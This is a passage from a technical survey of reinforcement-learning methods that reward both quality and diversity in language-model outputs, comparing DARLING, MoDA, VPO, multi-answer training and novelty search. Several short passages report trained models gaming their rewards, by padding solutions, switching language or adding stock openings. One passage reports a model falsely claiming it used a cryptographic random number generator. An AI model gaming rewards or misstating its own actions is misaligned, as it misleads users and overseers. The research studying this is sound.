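Gating is cruder than multiplication for answers near the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a thief metaphor with a quality of 0.51 would get full credit for its diversity and one with 0.49 would get none, although no reader could notice the difference in quality. If both had a diversity score of 1, multiplication would give them rewards of 0.51 and 0.49.

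Multiplication seems to need no weight, since multiplying every diversity score by ten leaves the order of the rewards unchanged. But it depends on where the quality scale has its zero. Adding a constant c to every quality score makes no difference in ordinary GRPO, whereas here

(q + c) · d = q · d + c · d

so the constant acts as a weight on added diversity. If the four qualities were 10.9, 10.8, 10.7 and 10.1, the garbled sentence would again score above average. This matters because developers usually train reward models only on which of two answers people prefer, which leaves the zero arbitrary. Scores can also be negative, and then the product favours the more common of two equally bad answers. Albalak and colleagues first pass the score through a logistic curve, which keeps it between 0 and 1 and pushes scores far below a chosen threshold close to zero. Their product therefore behaves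 like a soft gate.

Even with a sensible zero, multiplication can favour a poor answer when the good ones are nearly all alike. If seven of eight answers are river metaphors with a quality of 0.9, each differs from only one of the other seven, so its reward is 0.9 × 1/7 ≈ 0.13. If the eighth is a garbled sentence with a quality of 0.2, it differs from all seven metaphors and gets a higher reward of 0.2.

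GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, object that multiplication can rank a varied but poor model above a better one. Suppose "river" and "thief" are worth 1 and nonsense is worth 0. A model that says "river" 90% of the time and "thief" 10% is never wrong, but its expected product of quality and diversity is only 0.18. A model that gives each of the three answers a third of the time gets 0.44. An even split between the two good answers gets 0.50, so multiplication still ranks the best model first, but the order below it is questionable. The objection is weaker for training that scores each answer separately, because a worthless answer then earns zero and never gets a positive advantage. It is stronger for the polychromic objective, which can give credit to a wrong answer.

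Instead of using any of the three rules, GX-Chen and colleagues replace the diversity term with uncertainty about the reward. Their method draws a reward function at random from several and scores a set by its best answer under that function. Suppose half of users want the answer "river", half want "thief", and the model gives two answers. A model that always says "river" satisfies 50% of users, while one that picks each answer at random with equal probability satisfies 75% on average. Nonsense doesn't raise the score because no user wants it. The hard part is then choosing the reward functions.

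*GARDO* (2025), a method for image generators, multiplies the advantage, rather than the reward, by a diversity score, and only when the advantage is positive. An image of even slightly below-average quality therefore keeps its full penalty, however unusual it is.

### DARLING

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Meta, September 2025) introduces Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING), which multiplies each answer's quality score by its diversity score. The diversity score is the share of the other answers that fall outside the answer's semantic cluster. The clusters come from an equivalence classifier, a small model that reads two answers and predicts whether they mean the same thing.

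In the paper's example, a model writes four short jokes about programming, two of which play on the double meaning of "bug". Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three and gets 2/3. Each of the remaining two jokes differs from all three others and gets 1.

The Meta team trained the classifier on NoveltyBench's human labels, but increased its maximum input from 512 tokens to 8,192. The classifier matched the human labels on 78% of held-out pairs, about as often as NoveltyBench's own classifier and more often than GPT-4o or o1-mini on the same pairs.

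They then trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with eight answers per prompt. The table compares the original models with the versions trained by GRPO and by DARLING. AlpacaEval gives the percentage of prompts on which a judge model picks the Llama model's answer over GPT-4-turbo's, after adjusting for length. EQ-Bench rates creative writing on an Elo scale. The last column gives the number of distinct answers out of ten on NoveltyBench.

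| Model | Training | AlpacaEval | EQ-Bench | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 31.9 | 636 | 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRPO | 48.7 | 659 | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DARLING | 55.2 | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 44.6 | 737 | 2.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GRPO | 73.3 | 1261 | 2.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DARLING | 80.4 | 1531 | 4.26 |

GRPO reduced the smaller model's distinct answers by more than half, while DARLING preserved them and improved quality further. The larger model ended up more varied than it was before training. NoveltyBench counts distinct answers with a classifier trained on the same human labels as DARLING's classifier, so the measure is close to the training reward. Other teams have found smaller gains when re-running the method.

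The sample answers look worse than the scores. One user asked for a single shop to buy a leather wallet from, without the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model said Amazon four times. After DARLING training, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, and explained its choice each time. When asked to pick a number between 1 and 100, the original model chose 53 four times, while the trained model chose 53 twice, 67 once and 73 once. In three of those four answers, the trained model falsely claimed to have used a cryptographically strong random number generator.

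DARLING also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which accounts for much of the improvement in quality. Reward-model scores are noisy, and the division magnifies small differences between them. For example, four answers scoring 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 get the same advantages as four scoring 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Without the division, plain GRPO on the 8-billion-parameter model scored 52.6 on AlpacaEval, so this change accounts for 3.8 points of DARLING's 6.4-point gain. On the creative-writing half of Arena-Hard, another benchmark scored by a judge, GRPO rose from 61.1 to 68.1 without the division, and DARLING scored 68.8.

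The extra variety comes from the diversity reward, since plain GRPO without the division still gave only 2.28 distinct answers. But the reward worked much better without the division, giving 5.49 distinct answers instead of 3.35 with it.

For mathematics, the team trained a second classifier to tell whether two solutions use different strategies. Its output matched the labels on 89% of 200 held-out pairs, but those labels came from Llama 3.3 70B, not from people. The team then trained base versions of Qwen3 on 10,000 problems and tested them on four competition benchmarks. Compared with GRPO, DARLING raised average pass@1 by 3.51 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.90 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. It raised pass@128 by 7.62 and 10.16 points, respectively. The appendix's scores for the larger model imply a pass@1 gain of 3.9 points, about twice the stated figure.

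The largest gains came on HMMT, the hardest of the four benchmarks. The smaller model's pass@128 there was 27.1% before training, 26.7% after GRPO and 39.2% after DARLING. HMMT has only 30 problems, so the difference between the two methods is about four problems.

The gains may come partly from groups in which all eight solutions are correct. GRPO learns nothing from these groups, but DARLING can still learn because it favours the rarer strategies. It cannot learn from a group that falls into a single cluster, because every diversity score is then zero and correct answers earn no more than wrong ones.

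### Gaming a count of words

A simpler diversity score is the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in no other answer in the group. When the Meta team multiplied quality by this score, the 8-billion-parameter model did nearly as well on AlpacaEval as with the classifier (53.8 against 55.2), but it gave only 3.59 distinct answers out of ten because it had learned to vary its wording more than its ideas.

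On mathematics, the word-based score lowered average pass@1 to 22.5%, from 23.4% under plain GRPO. The model often switched to another language or commented on the difficulty of the problem, since either produces word sequences that no other answer contains. In one solution, it gave the final answer and then added sections on which parts had been tough and what it had learned, and a prediction of how hard it would rate the problem.

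Neither multiplication nor a gate that requires a correct answer prevents this, for the same reason that DQO's padded solutions were not penalized. Chen and colleagues concluded that a reward based only on the outcome can inherently be gamed this way once another objective is added. A classifier that compares solution strategies should be harder to game, because adding a paragraph of reflections doesn't change the strategy.

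### MoDA

*Forty Shades of Blue* uses a gate in its method, Mode-Conditioned Diversity Alignment (MoDA). The model answers each prompt once in each of six numbered roles. The roles have no described personality and share all the model's weights, so any differences between them must come from training. Under DQO, independently drawn answers can still match. The roles address this problem because the model can learn to say "river" as role 1 and "thief" as role 2. Without a role label, the model gives a single ordinary answer.

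Each prompt has its own quality threshold. Before training, the starting model writes five answers to the prompt and a reward model scores them. The threshold is

lowest score + α · (highest score − average score)

If the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. A prompt on which the starting model does badly therefore has a lower threshold. Every answer gets a quality reward that is zero at the threshold and levels off at a fixed maximum above it and a fixed minimum below it. An answer at or above the threshold also gets 100 times its diversity, which is half the distance to its nearest neighbour.

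The weight on diversity is so large that quality hardly matters among the answers that pass the gate. The training settings list a base reward of 0.5, which is probably the maximum of the quality reward. If so, a difference of 0.01 in diversity changes the reward as much as going from the worst quality to the best. The method relies almost entirely on the gate to keep answers good.

Separate penalties apply to answers that run past 512 tokens, use the wrong language, break the format or mention their role label. Even with these penalties, a second model, GLM-4-9B, mixed languages so badly that it needed a much larger language penalty. It also learned to open with phrases such as "As a model", apparently because the reward model gives long answers higher scores. Removing those openings raised its NoveltyBench quality score from 2.74 to 3.30, still below the 4.14 it had before training.

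The main tests used Qwen3-8B. Training with the reasoning mode off raised the average distance between answers from 0.132 to 0.482 and the Vendi score from 1.83 to 4.40 on held-out open-ended prompts from Infinite-Chat, the dataset used in *Artificial Hivemind*. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks, answered without role labels, rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. Most of the gain came from two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA (22.2% to 57.9%) and HellaSwag (48.4% to 73.4%).

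With reasoning on, the average distance rose from 0.136 to 0.909, which is as much a warning sign as a success. A distance of 0.909 means a similarity of about 0.09, slightly below the median Schaeffer and colleagues found between answers to *different* prompts. The comparison is rough because the embedding models may differ, but it suggests that some answers no longer addressed the question. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports a quality figure of 76.8% beside this distance, but that figure is the benchmark accuracy without role labels, so it does not measure the quality of the varied answers.

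The ablations change one part of the method at a time and show the gate's effect. All of them use Qwen3-8B with reasoning off. The first row is the original model with role labels added to its prompts.

| Training reward | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.9 | 56.6 | 0.145 |
| Quality only | 63.2 | 61.8 | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 61.1 | 10.7 | 0.993 |
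| Added, weight 1 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 0.204 |
| Added, weight 10 | 64.5 | 5.7 | 0.976 |
| Added, weight 100 | 61.6 | 5.4 | 0.970 |
| Gated, weight 100 | 73.2 | 71.6 | 0.257 |

With a weight of 10 or 100, addition did as much damage as rewarding diversity alone. The answers became almost unrelated to one another, and accuracy with roles fell to about 5%. The gated version also used a weight of 100 but had the highest accuracy in both columns. Its distance of 0.257 is well below the 0.482 in the main results, perhaps because the ablation runs made two passes through the data instead of four.

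Numbered roles seem to matter less than the gate. A version trained with "You are Role 1" on every answer reached a distance of 0.239 and an accuracy of 69.9% with the label. Six written personas, such as a patient educator and a skeptical analyst, did slightly worse on both measures. In one example, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times when asked for a well-received book. After training, the six roles named six different books, but four of the titles contained the word "night".

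### Gates for stories and mathematics

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, use a gate when scoring stories in groups of ten. Each story's quality score is the average of three yes-or-no checks: whether it follows the prompt, is complete and is free of comments about the writing task. A badly flawed story gets −1. Stories that pass at least two checks also get a diversity score, which averages how much they add to the group's variety of genres, styles, tones and names. Early in training, when many stories fail, the model learns mainly from the quality score.

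A gate gives no diversity signal to a model whose outputs never reach its quality threshold. Before reinforcement learning, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos trained a base model on fiction, then restored its ability to follow instructions by adding some or all of the difference between the base and instruction-tuned weights. Models given 40% or less of the difference never stayed above the threshold, so they didn't learn to vary their stories, while models given between 50% and 90% did learn to. The model given all of it started with the highest quality but had too little freedom left to become more diverse.

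With 60% restored, Llama 3.1 8B's diversity score rose from 0.378 to 0.705 and its quality from 0.922 to 0.990, both relative to the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning without the fiction training reached a diversity of only 0.447, so the gate doesn't explain most of the gain. The choice of diversity score in the reward mattered too. When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos rewarded cosine distance instead, the stories were about as far apart in embedding space (0.230 against 0.226), but their diversity score was 0.486.

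Three people also rated sets of five stories for 30 prompts, on scales from 1 to 5. They gave the gated method 3.87 for diversity and DQO 2.82, with quality about 4.0 for both. A third method, based on preference pairs, had the largest cosine distance but produced mostly unfinished stories, and the raters gave it 1.79 for quality and only 2.95 for diversity. Readers may be reluctant to call a set of bad stories diverse, which would be a reason to make diversity credit depend on quality.

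In mathematics, correctness can serve as the gate. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives a bonus only to correct solutions, equal to 1 minus the solution's similarity to the nearest other solution in its group or in a memory of earlier solutions. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) also restricts the bonus to correct solutions and caps it, on the grounds that diversity is much easier to achieve than correctness, especially on hard problems.

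*ExTra* adds its bonus to the advantage after GRPO has divided by the standard deviation. Suppose all six solutions to a problem are correct, five with a bonus of 0.05 and one with 0.30. If the bonus were part of the reward, the division would give the five an advantage of −0.45 each and the sixth +2.24, so training would make five correct solutions less likely. Adding the bonus after the division gives all six a small positive advantage.

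On six mathematics benchmarks, this bonus alone raised Qwen3-1.7B's average pass@1 from 47.1% under GRPO to 51.1%, and its pass@16 from 66.4% to 70.6%. The full method also restarts failed problems from promising partial solutions. Hu and colleagues kept that part fixed and varied the weight on the bonus.

| Weight on the bonus | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0 | 65.2 |
| 0.5 | 48.2 | 68.2 |
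| 1 | 52.0 | 73.2 |
| 5 | 41.6 | 60.9 |

A bonus with a weight of 5 did worse than no bonus, even though only correct solutions could earn it, so the weight still matters when the bonus is gated on correctness. Replacing embeddings with four-word sequences lowered pass@1 by one point and pass@16 by five, which fits the Meta team's finding that word counts reward rephrasing.

### Why do DARLING and MoDA disagree about addition?

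In DARLING's own comparison, addition did nearly as well as multiplication. It gave 5.23 distinct answers instead of 5.49 and scored 53.2 on AlpacaEval instead of 55.2. On the creative-writing half of Arena-Hard, addition was slightly ahead, 69.2 to 68.8, well within the margin of error. The Meta team preferred multiplication mainly because it needs no rescaling and no weight to tune. *Forty Shades of Blue* describes addition as highly sensitive to the weight.

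The main difference is probably scale. The Meta team standardised both scores before adding them (subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation), so neither could dominate. For the four answers at the start of this section, standardising is equivalent to a diversity weight of about 1.9, below the 2.4 at which the garbled sentence overtakes the better river answer. MoDA's additive versions used raw scores. Their quality reward has a lower limit, so at a diversity weight of 10 a strange enough answer can make up for the lowest possible quality score.

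DARLING's diversity score also stops rising once an answer differs from all the others, so the thief and the garbled sentence both get 1. Embedding distance keeps rising as a text drifts away from the rest of the group, so rewarding it encourages the model to go off topic.

MoDA's roles may also contribute. Its additive models failed only when the prompt included a role label, and without one they stayed close to the original model's accuracy. DARLING has no role labels, so any damage would have shown up in its ordinary answers.

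Addition works even worse when every output in the group gets the same diversity score, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and so cancels that score. Gao and colleagues found that increasing the weight on such a term made the model collapse more.

At a weight of 1, MoDA's additive version improved both accuracy and diversity over the original model, which agrees with the Meta team's result. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 increased the average distance from 0.204 to 0.976, and *Forty Shades of Blue* reports no runs with weights in between. A weight of 2 or 3 might have matched the gated version's average distance of 0.257, but finding it would take several training runs, whereas the gated version worked with a weight of 100.

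## What changes when the model writes the whole set in one response?

In most of the methods so far, the model writes each answer in a group without access to the others. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) uses this to explain why pressing a chatbot's regenerate button ten times often produces one idea in ten phrasings. If a model answers "river" with probability 0.8 and "thief" with probability 0.2, two independent answers match 68% of the time.

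The model can also write both answers in one response. Language models generate text one token at a time, and each token's probabilities depend on all the text before it, so the second answer can depend on the first:

p(y₁, y₂) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁)

If a model always follows "river" with "thief" and "thief" with "river", its two-answer lists never contain a repeat, even if it still starts with "river" 80% of the time. In principle, a model that writes the whole list can produce any joint distribution over answers, including the determinantal one that DQO aims for, which independent sampling can't produce.

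The difference matters most when the model is unsure. Suppose a patient has one of three illnesses, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the model may name two. If it lists the two most likely illnesses, the list includes the right one 80% of the time. If it makes two independent guesses, it does best by naming the illnesses with probabilities of about 61%, 35% and 3%, and the guesses include the right one only 61% of the time.

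Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, tested this without any training. Five Qwen3 models solved GSM8K word problems, either in separate samples or by listing several solutions in one response. Listing gave more varied solutions with every model. For Qwen3-8B, the share of distinct arithmetic steps rose from 35% to 64%, while average accuracy hardly changed (91% to 90%). Part of that rise is due to the lists being smaller, because a smaller set has fewer chances to repeat a step. The lists held 2.8 usable solutions on average, compared with 4.2 for the sets of separate samples.

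The chance of getting any correct solution fell at least slightly for all five models when they listed their solutions in one response instead of sampling them separately. This is partly because listing produced fewer solutions. But the chance also fell when the model was shown its earlier solutions and asked for one more each time, which produced about as many solutions as separate sampling. An early mistake may carry over to later solutions.

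A model that writes the whole set in one response can see its earlier answers, which lets it avoid repetition but doesn't reward it for doing so. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues call these the capacity and the incentive for diversity. If the reward for a list is the sum of its answers' quality scores, three copies of a river metaphor that scores 0.9 get a reward of 2.7, while three different metaphors that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 get 2.4. Training on that reward would teach the model to repeat its highest-scoring answer.

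### Multi-answer reinforcement learning

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Isha Puri and colleagues train a model to reason once and then list K answers. The reward is the number of correct answers in the list. A format rule sets the reward to zero if any two answers are the same, since otherwise the model could earn the maximum by writing one correct answer K times.

What this reward favours depends on K and on N, the number of correct answers that exist.

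| Correct answers (N) | Answers listed (K) | What earns the highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The correct answer, as in ordinary training |
| 1 | More than 1 | Any list that contains the correct answer (pass@K) |
| More than 1 | Up to N | K different correct answers |
| More than 1 | N or more | A list with every correct answer |

In a second version, the model also states a confidence for each answer. The reward then subtracts the Brier score, which is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives tuberculosis 0.4, pneumonia 0.3 and bronchitis 0.3, and only pneumonia is correct, the penalty is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.09) / 3 ≈ 0.25.

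Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers on three tasks. In DDXPlus, the model diagnoses a patient from a list of symptoms, and most cases have several plausible diagnoses. The second task uses trivia questions from HotPotQA, each with one right answer, but with one or both relevant paragraphs removed. In the third, MBPP, the model writes short programs. They compared the results with those of a model trained to give one answer, which they either sampled three times or prompted for three answers at once.

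| Task | Method | Coverage | First answer correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Trained for one, sampled three times | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| Diagnosis | Trained for one, prompted for three | 0.67 | 0.42 | 695 |
| Diagnosis | Trained for three | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |
| Trivia | Trained for one, sampled three times | 0.17 | 0.19 | 1,466 |
| Trivia | Trained for one, prompted for three | 0.23 | 0.17 | 551 |
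| Trivia | Trained for three | 0.27 | 0.19 | 544 |
| Programs | Trained for one, sampled three times | 0.98 | 0.29 | 512 |
| Programs | Trained for one, prompted for three | 0.95 | 0.35 | 695 |
| Programs | Trained for three | 1.35 | 0.49 | 235 |

For the sampled answers, "first" means one picked at random. Coverage is defined as the share of the three answers that are correct, but the scores for programs exceed 1, so they must be counts. The two diagnosis columns must use different standards of correctness, because otherwise they would match for the sampled answers: a randomly picked sample is right as often as the average one.

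Training for three answers gave the highest coverage on every task. Most of the token savings on diagnosis and trivia came from the list format, though, since the model trained for one answer used nearly as few tokens when it listed three. On trivia, the format also accounted for more than half of the gain in coverage. The gain on programs was the largest, but the baseline was weak. Single-answer training reached 29%, while the untrained model reached 34% with just the first program it wrote when asked for three.

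The programs also show that small differences can satisfy a uniqueness rule. Two programs count as different if their syntax trees differ. In one example, the model wrote three functions to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. One repeatedly divides by ten. The other two convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in which intermediate values they store.

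The version with confidences kept coverage about the same and made the confidences more accurate on diagnosis and programs. For the first program in the list, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.54 to 0.37. On trivia, the gap was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer and a confidence. The list-writing model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, although fewer than 30% of its lists contained the right answer. The reward didn't require the confidences to add up to 1, and training didn't correct this tendency.

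### Vector Policy Optimization

A uniqueness rule penalizes exact copies, but two answers can differ in wording and still have the same strengths and weaknesses. Vector Policy Optimization (VPO), from Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, addresses this by scoring quality with several sub-scores instead of one number. For a program, the result of each test can be a sub-score.

The model writes m answers in one response. The algorithm draws random weightings of the sub-scores, finds the best answer in the list under each weighting, and averages those best scores:

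R(S) = average over w of max w · r(y)

Here r(y) is the vector of sub-scores for answer y, w is a set of weights that add up to 1, and the maximum is over the answers in the list S. All weightings are equally likely.

Suppose the model plans routes through a maze, with one score for gold and one for diamonds. A gold route scores (0.9, 0.2), a diamond route (0.3, 0.8) and a mixed route (0.65, 0.65). With weight w on gold and 1 − w on diamonds, the gold route is worth 0.2 + 0.7w and the diamond route 0.8 − 0.5w, so the gold route is better whenever w is above 0.5. Averaged evenly over w from 0 to 1, the gold and diamond routes are each worth 0.55 and the mixed route 0.65. A set containing the gold and diamond routes averages 0.70 if the better one is used at each weight, because each does well where the other does poorly.

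| Three routes in the list | R |
|---|---|
| Gold, gold, gold | 0.55 |
| Mixed, mixed, mixed | 0.65 |
| Gold, gold, diamond | 0.70 |
| Gold, diamond, mixed | 0.72 |

The second copy of the gold route adds nothing because it is never better than the first. Repeating the route carries no penalty, but it wastes a place in the list. Ordinary training with equal weights would favour the mixed route every time because it has the highest average.

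VPO has no separate diversity score, so a strange but worthless answer earns no reward. Its reward is a special case of one that GX-Chen and colleagues built from uncertainty about what users want. They sample answers independently, whereas VPO's model writes them in sequence.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that the best lists under R are diverse. They call an answer *supported* if it is the single best one for some range of weightings. If the list has room for every supported answer, every optimal list contains them all. Otherwise, every optimal list has m distinct answers, and a longer list would score strictly higher. The main step of the proof is that adding a missing supported answer raises the maximum for the weightings where that answer is best and doesn't lower it for any others, so a list with a free or wasted place can always be improved.

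In the proposition, answers are distinct only if their sub-scores differ, so two unrelated stories with identical scores count as one answer. Some useful compromises also earn nothing. For example, a route that scores (0.5, 0.5) is better for diamonds than the gold route and better for gold than the diamond route, but at every weighting one of those two routes beats it. The proof describes only the best lists, and training may not find them.

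### Results with Vector Policy Optimization

The four main experiments used lists of three answers:

- **Maze:** a 9 × 9 grid where no route can reach both the gold and the diamonds within the step limit. The other two sub-scores are for reaching the exit and avoiding lava.
- **MuSiQue:** questions that require combining several paragraphs, with sub-scores for citing each paragraph and for the final answer.
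- **EUREQA:** puzzles with five hidden names, one sub-score for each.
- **ToolRL:** calls to software tools, with sub-scores for the format, the tool's name, and the names and values of its arguments.

The table shows the average best score among 30 candidates, under the fixed weighting that GRPO trained on. VPO and multi-answer RL each produced their 30 candidates as ten lists of three. Max@k training rewards independent answers for the best score in their group.

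| Task | Untrained | GRPO | Max@k | Multi-answer RL | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.714 | 0.432 | 0.577 | 0.436 | 0.593 |
| MuSiQue | 0.423 | 0.728 | 0.802 | 0.633 | 0.832 |
| EUREQA | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.267 | 0.279 |
| ToolRL | 0.123 | 0.925 | 0.954 | 0.905 | 0.952 |

VPO beat GRPO on all four tasks, even though the table uses GRPO's own weighting. Compared with max@k training, VPO was slightly behind on ToolRL and slightly ahead on the other tasks, except EUREQA, where its lead was larger. When three candidates were drawn at random from the 30, VPO was not the best method on any task. But random draws break up the lists. When Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues kept the lists whole, VPO led on the maze with two or more candidates.

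On the maze, the untrained model produced more varied routes than any trained model. Most of its routes were poor, so its best of three scored only 0.341 against VPO's 0.512, but with ten candidates it caught up. VPO preserved far more of the original variety than GRPO did, but not all of it.

The multi-answer baseline shows the effect of the list format without VPO's reward. It used one fixed weighting and gave no credit for duplicates. On the maze, it scored almost the same as GRPO, and its routes had similar sub-scores, differing by 0.19 on average compared with 1.01 for VPO. But on EUREQA, the list format alone gave most of VPO's improvement over GRPO, and the baseline's lists were about as varied as VPO's.

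Further tests gave little support to other explanations for the gains. On MuSiQue, GRPO with three times as many samples per question scored 0.763 for the best of three, compared with 0.779 for VPO. A higher sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not change the gap on MuSiQue but more than halved it on EUREQA. A model that received the desired weighting in its prompt learned to ignore that weighting. Each method had only one training run per task, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

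Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model and tested it on 279 later competition problems from LiveCodeBench. GRPO's model solved more with a single attempt, but VPO's model overtook it as the number of attempts grew. They then used each model inside OpenEvolve, an evolutionary search program in which a model repeatedly revises earlier programs using their test results. On 32 very hard problems, the search with GRPO's model stalled early, while the search with VPO's model kept solving new ones over 200 rounds. But VPO's model was already better at these problems without the search. Its best program out of 30 passed 44% of the checks on average, compared with 26% for GRPO's model.

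VPO needs sub-scores that rank answers differently. On UltraFeedback, a set of general chat prompts, a reward model supplied five sub-scores, such as honesty and helpfulness, but their correlation was 0.95. VPO's best of 50 scored 0.776 against 0.779 for GRPO, and its single answers scored 0.700 against 0.741.

### Credit inside a list

VPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Unlike a bonus shared by a whole group of independent samples, this credit doesn't cancel out under GRPO, because the group contains several lists and a varied list can score above the group average.

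Shared credit still doesn't show which item earned the reward. The table applies three rules to the earlier set of two rivers and a thief, which is scored by the number of different ideas. The last two depend on the order of the list.

| Credit given to each item | River | River | Thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole list's reward | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gains from this item onwards | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| This item's own gain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

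Leave-one-out credit would give both rivers zero, which makes sense for independent samples because neither came first. In a list, the model wrote the second river after the first, so the second one caused the repetition.

Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2025) object in *Rank-GRPO* to giving every token the whole list's reward, because a poor item near the end then gets credit for the good items before it. As with shared credit for independent samples, this error averages out but adds noise. The noise is worst at the end of the list, where quality is already lowest.

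In one experiment, small models were trained to recommend films in response to Reddit conversations. A film earned credit only if the user had responded well to it and it hadn't appeared earlier in the list. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with GRPO, its 20 recommendations included 21.9% of the films users liked. This rose to 23.0% when each item got credit for its own gain and those of later items, and to 23.7% when each item got credit only for its own gain. The three methods ranked in the same order for two smaller models.

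Own-gain credit can lead to a worse set when items need to complement each other. In the maze example, the mixed route would earn the most as the first route, at 0.65. The best second route would then be gold, and the pair would score 0.695, less than the 0.70 for gold and diamond. If the first route also received credit for later gains, it would be rewarded for leaving more for the second route to add. Film recommendations depend less on one another, which may be why own-gain credit worked best there.

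*Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its model lists follow-up questions for chatbot users. The words of each question get credit for that question's quality, plus discounted credit for the quality of later questions. All the questions share the credit for how many user intentions the list covers. In a one-week test on live traffic, users clicked 3.25% more often than they did with a model trained by GRPO on the same rewards. Human judges also slightly preferred the new lists.

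The gain came despite a lenient measure of coverage. The measure converts the similarity between a question and an intention into a probability, and a similarity of zero becomes 0.5. It would therefore give three irrelevant questions together an 87.5% probability of covering an intention.

*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) generates images independently and, for each goal, credits the best image with its lead over the runner-up. Under this rule, the three maze routes would get 0.25 for gold (the gold route), 0.15 for diamonds (the diamond route), and nothing (the mixed route). Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues suggest extending VPO with similar credit for individual answers but haven't tested it.

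Shared credit is simpler and can be enough. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to present several viewpoints in one response and gives every token the same reward for coverage, uniqueness and format. *Hint-Guided Diversified Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to outline up to five approaches to a problem, select one and work it out. A correct final answer earns a bonus if the outlines differ. With a 7-billion-parameter model, pass@3 on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, was 53.7% for GRPO, 60.2% for this method without the diversity bonus and 64.8% with it. More than half of the improvement over GRPO therefore came from other parts of the method, which include imitating a much larger model's examples.

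### Order and length

Neither the count of correct answers nor VPO's reward depends on the order of the list, so neither directly trains a model to put its best answer first. This matters if the user reads only one answer. Puri and colleagues found that their model usually started with the answer it treated as most likely. Zhu and colleagues' own-gain credit had a stronger effect on order. Early in training, relevant films appeared anywhere in the list, but they moved towards the top as training continued, because an item that could appear later earns its credit sooner if it is placed earlier.

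Later positions also tend to get weaker training. In *SLIDE*, Zhan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model for the shopping site Taobao to write its search results as one list. Its top 20 results then contained a relevant product 18.4% less often than when the same model searched for each product separately. One cause was that the training lists put purchased products first, and purchases are rare, so the later positions had few good examples. They improved the lists by training a small model to copy results that a teacher model had found through separate searches. With larger teachers, the lists were better than the original model's separate searches.

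Length limits how many answers a model can list in one response. When Puri and colleagues increased the number of diagnoses per response from two to five, the share that were correct fell from 78% to 62%, although the number correct rose from about 1.6 to 3.1. A list also takes longer to produce than the same answers generated in parallel, and the model must process more earlier text for each new token. In the coding experiment, the model trained with VPO had to fit three programs into 4,096 tokens, the same limit the GRPO model had for one.

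A user who wants 30 answers will therefore probably need several lists, and the model generates each list independently. On the diagnosis task, ten lists of three contained about eight different diagnoses. That was twice as many as in 30 separate answers from the model trained to give one answer, but most of the 30 diagnoses were still repeats.

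## How do archives from quality-diversity search compare?

An archive is one way to avoid repeats across separately generated lists. It stores what a search has already found so that the system can compare each new answer with it. These archives come from evolutionary computation, where a program improves solutions by copying them with random changes and selecting among the copies.

### Novelty search

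Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search in 2008. It rewards a solution only for differing from earlier ones and ignores how good it is. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested it on simulated robots in a maze, describing each robot's behaviour by the place where it ended up. A robot's novelty is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

novelty(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

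Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones that were novel when they appeared. The algorithm then makes altered copies of the most novel robots.

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search in two mazes, the harder of which had dead ends that came close to the goal. Novelty search solved the harder maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 for a search that rewarded closeness to the goal and 4 for random selection. But when they removed two outer walls, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, because robots could keep reaching new places by wandering off into empty space. Text resembles the open maze because a model can keep producing new gibberish indefinitely.

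### MAP-Elites on a small grid

Quality-diversity search looks for the best solution of each kind. The simplest version is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in detail. The user chooses a few features and divides each into ranges, which gives a grid of cells. The algorithm starts with some random solutions and then repeats four steps:

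1. Pick a stored solution at random and make an altered copy.
2. Measure the copy's features to find its cell.
3. Measure the copy's quality.
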